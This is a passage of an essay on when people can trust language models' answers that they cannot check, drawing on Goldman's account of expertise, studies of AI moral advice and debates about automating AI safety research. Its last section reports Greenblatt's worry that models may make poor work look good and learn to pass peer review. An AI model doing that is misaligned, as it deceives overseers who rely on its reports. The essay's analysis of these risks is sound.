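Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. They will also share the user's mistakes if she gives them all the same account of her quarrel with her sister. A friend who hears only her side has the same weakness, but a cousin who has spoken to the sister does not. According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion can be worth having if that expert has separate evidence or looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasoning before agreeing. A second model can meet either condition by searching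 for new sources or testing the first model's claims.

Goldman treats *credentials* as a form of agreement, because the people who award a degree vouch that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. A model's nearest equivalents are its exam and benchmark scores. But a licensed doctor has also treated patients under supervision, so the same exam score is weaker evidence of competence in a model. Human credentials can also mislead. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many qualifications.

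An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has no personal interest in a dispute and doesn't risk a friendship by criticising the user, but its developer benefits if the user likes the answer and comes back. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is particularly hard for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they consult will share it. If most developers train on human approval, switching to another company's model may not remove the bias.

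Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can judge some of an expert's answers because those answers become easy to check later. In 2000 an ordinary resident of Santa Fe could not have worked out whether the city would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work, particularly when thousands of possible faults made a lucky guess unlikely.

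Language models have impressive records of this kind in mathematics, programming and forecasting. But nobody will ever be able to check whether the letter was the right choice. The user has to decide whether a model's record in other fields is any evidence of how well it does in this one.

Goldman allows trust to extend beyond the experts whose records people have checked. It is reasonable to think that the students those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for are competent too. Models have learned from a great deal of expert writing, but this connects them to experts more loosely than training connects a student, because an expert can watch a student work and correct mistakes that never appear in writing.

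### Does success on checkable problems count?

The first argument for trust is that models succeed at many kinds of task. The same systems prove theorems, write large programs and forecast elections, and it would be odd if such a general ability stopped exactly where people can no longer check it. Models have also been trained on far more accounts of family quarrels than any counsellor has read. In some of the transfer experiments described earlier, training on maths improved conversation, at least as rated by AI judges.

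The alternative to asking a model is often asking a person who has also had little useful feedback. A friend who has given advice for 20 years has seldom learned what would have happened if people had ignored it. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. Fields with regular feedback are an exception, but giving advice about quarrels isn't such a field. A mediocre model could therefore still give advice as good as that of the people the user would otherwise ask.

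Training on proofs rewards a model for correct answers, but training on advice can also reward it for answers that only sound correct. A more capable model may give better advice and also make bad advice more appealing, and its success at proofs doesn't show which ability has improved more. Users also can't tell where the model's ability ends, because skill at one task predicts skill at another less reliably in models than in people.

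The disagreement is clearer if she starts by giving equal probability to three hypotheses about a model. It may be good at both checkable work and advice, good only at checkable work, or good at neither. She then learns that it has done very well on a wide range of checkable problems. The probabilities are again made up.

| Hypothesis | Chance before | Chance of such success if the hypothesis is true | Chance after |
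|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| Good only at checkable work | 33% | 90% | 47% |
| Good at neither | 33% | 10% | 5% |

The model's success makes its advice more likely to be good, because it nearly rules out the model being bad at everything. But it doesn't distinguish between the first two hypotheses, so further success of the same kind could never raise the chance of good advice above 50 per cent.

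Someone who trusts the model can object that the second 90 per cent is too high, because a model with only narrow skills would probably have failed on many of these problems. Lowering that figure to 45 per cent raises the chance that the model is good at both to 62 per cent. The two sides can therefore agree about what models have achieved and still disagree about how surprising those achievements would be in a system skilled only at checkable work. Success on a wider range of problems supports trusting the model only if the new problems differ from those that developers could score during training.

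Better evidence would come from work that developers couldn't easily score during training but that somebody later tested. If a current model's research ideas kept their high scores after researchers carried them out, that would be evidence of general ability. So would a randomised trial in which people who took a model's advice did better than people who took a good human adviser's. If each new model made large gains in mathematics but its research judgment barely improved, that would be evidence of narrow ability.

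The evidence is mixed. Models' success at forecasting is impressive, but it doesn't distinguish the hypotheses well, because developers can score forecasts automatically once the date has passed and train models on old questions. In the small test of research judgment, even the best model scored lower than experienced researchers, which points towards narrower ability.

### Moral advice

No later event shows whether ethical advice was right, so researchers have mostly asked people which advice they prefer. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, published in full in 2025. In the study, 900 people recruited online rated advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy,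 thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a person reading quickly might struggle to accept an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He saw no reason to trust the average of such casual judgments over Appiah's own. His objection is strongest where the right answer is unwelcome or depends on a subtle distinction. But Appiah could also be wrong, and the study can't show whether the mistake was his or the readers'.

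Using expert judges deals with part of this objection. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared Appiah with the older GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas from his column. They chose dilemmas published after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned his answers, and showed it one of his replies so that their styles would be similar. The judges were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 ethics scholars and members of the clergy. None knew who had written which advice.

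The judges found the two sources about equally useful when they rated them separately. When they had to choose, they preferred the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Still, their choices suggest that experts, as well as laypeople, can find a model's moral advice impressive.

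Raters also respond to things other than the advice. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that participants preferred the model's advice in 53.7 per cent of cases when they didn't know its source, and in 46.8 per cent when they knew the source of the same advice. Before seeing any advice, people had wanted the model's help with only 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. Seeing the advice may have changed some minds, but the researchers had also changed the question from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful.

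Good writing can have a similar effect. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of undergraduate writers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style. Meincke and colleagues tried to match the style in their own study, but they acknowledge that participants still judged substance and delivery together. Terwiesch, one of those colleagues, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its advice is good.

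These ratings show that many people, probably including some experts, find a model's moral advice useful and acceptable. They can't show that the advice is right unless the raters can recognise right answers, which is the point in dispute. An expert's answers wouldn't settle whether the advice is right either. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on difficult cases. At best, it could predict what that ethicist would say. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about general principles as well as particular cases.

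A more basic doubt is whether anyone is a moral expert. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible and that a machine could have it. If there are no moral facts, a model can't be better than people at finding them, though it could still help someone work out what they value.

### Considerations and verdicts

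The user can benefit from a model's answer without accepting its verdict. She can treat the answer as a source of *considerations*, meaning facts, arguments and possibilities to weigh for herself. If the verdict is that she should apologise by letter, the considerations might be that an apology for her tone wouldn't commit her to anything about their mother's care, and that her sister may see a letter as a way of avoiding a conversation.

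Goldman's account of expertise helps explain why this is safer. He distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise, from secondary questions about the existing arguments and who holds which view. An expert in his strong sense knows a lot about both. In a weaker sense, someone who knows the arguments thoroughly is an expert even if their answers to the primary questions are wrong. A model that accurately explains what philosophers have written about promises is an expert in at least the weaker sense, and anyone with a library can check its explanation.

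The user can also judge many considerations that she would never have thought of. For example, she knows how her sister reacts to letters, which the model may have no information about. A bad verdict ruins her decision if she follows it, but one bad consideration among six doesn't have to.

But a list of considerations can still mislead her, even if each one is sound. A model might give five reasons to apologise and one feeble reason not to, and she can't easily notice what it has left out. She can reduce the problem by asking for the best case for each option before she says which she prefers, or by asking a second model what is missing.

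She is sometimes better off following the model's verdict than weighing the considerations herself. If she would choose well 60 per cent of the time and the model 70 per cent, she would do better to defer, even though the model is often wrong. But she doesn't know either number, and she may overrate her own judgment as easily as the model's. Deferring is more reasonable when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, as it would be if the model suggested waiting a day before she wrote, than when she is deciding whether to break off contact.

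Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions, even to a reliable adviser. If the user apologises only because a model told her to, she may not understand what she did wrong, and her sister might reasonably think less of the apology.

### Philosophy

The computer scientist Wei Dai has worried for years about relying on AI for philosophy, because people don't know how to recognise progress there. Mathematicians can say what a proof is, but philosophers have no agreed description of how they get from a confusing question to a good answer. An argument may seem decisive for decades before someone thinks of an objection. Developers therefore can't write a program to score philosophical answers, and a model trained to satisfy philosophers might only learn to persuade them. Dai also fears that AI could speed up technology much more than it speeds up wise thinking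 about how to use it.

Some philosophers go further and argue that a field with so much disagreement among its leading thinkers has no experts in the strong sense. If leading philosophers are split over free will, many of them must be wrong about it, and an outsider can't tell which ones.

Yet people do recognise some philosophical progress quickly. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two examples of people who seemed to have a justified, true belief without knowledge. Most philosophers soon accepted that the traditional definition of knowledge was incomplete, though they still disagree about what should replace it. If a model found a counterexample this clear, readers wouldn't need to trust the model, because they could judge the example for themselves. Dai's worry applies most strongly to deciding what to believe once all the arguments are known.

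### Handing over AI safety research

The stakes would be much higher if AI developers deferred to models about how to make later models safe. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that the best current plan for managing the risks of AI depends on automating much of safety research, probably in a hurry. Soon afterwards, people would hand AI systems the remaining research and decisions about risk. The hope is that if the first systems are trustworthy and competent enough, they will ensure that their successors are too.

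Greenblatt objects that this work includes the tasks models do worst. Somebody has to decide which research matters most, how dangerous a new system is and whether a proposed solution would work on systems far more capable than any that exist. The answers are very hard to check, so if models make their work look better than it is, people may not notice that the research is failing. In the resulting future, which he calls "Slopolis", even very capable systems produce poor work that looks good, and they might not detect that it is poor.

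An error here could also spread. If a model makes a mistake about how to train its successor, the successor could inherit the fault and might then help to judge the next model, whereas a mechanic's mistake about one gearbox harms one customer.

Greenblatt thinks that once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, people will have few good alternatives to handing over the work, apart from buying more time, because the necessary research will be too extensive and too novel for people to judge effectively. He therefore wants researchers to focus on making models useful for the hardest conceptual work and to build difficult tests of it.

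One reply is that developers will fix the problem for commercial reasons, since they also want models to do reliable research on making AI more capable. Greenblatt thinks this might help a lot, depending on how they do it. They might collect better training data for commercial tasks that are fairly easy to check, or design their research around measures a program can score. Neither would do much for questions on which experts disagree. He thinks a method that made models try equally hard at everything would probably solve most of the problem, provided the models weren't secretly working against their developers.

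Another reply is to have models check each other. Greenblatt tried this on his own projects. He estimates that instructions and reviews designed for the particular fault together solved roughly 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of a related one, but he had to use his own judgment to design the fixes. Reviewers also seemed to become less reliable when the system doing the work had already used reviews to guide itself, presumably because it had learned what would pass review.

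The AI company employee who had objected to Greenblatt's tone was more hopeful about improving the handover, and suggested building many training tasks for automated safety researchers, much as developers do for other skills. A sceptic answered that this works only while people can still produce or recognise better results than the models. Someone else pointed out that some tasks have clear answers even when no human can do them well, such as predicting the result of an experiment.

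That last suggestion is promising for the parts of safety research that experiments can settle. A model with a long record of correctly predicting experimental results would have earned trust in the way Goldman describes. But whether a much more powerful system is safe enough to release depends partly on situations that no experiment has covered, and waiting for the outcome could be disastrous.

Researchers can also ask models for considerations here, such as possible flaws, experiments and objections, and make the decisions themselves. This is sensible with current models because a researcher can often test a suggested flaw without trusting the model that found it. But it protects people only as long as they understand the considerations well enough to weigh them. If Greenblatt is right that the research will become too hard for humans to judge, a person who approves each decision will in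 practice be deferring to the model.
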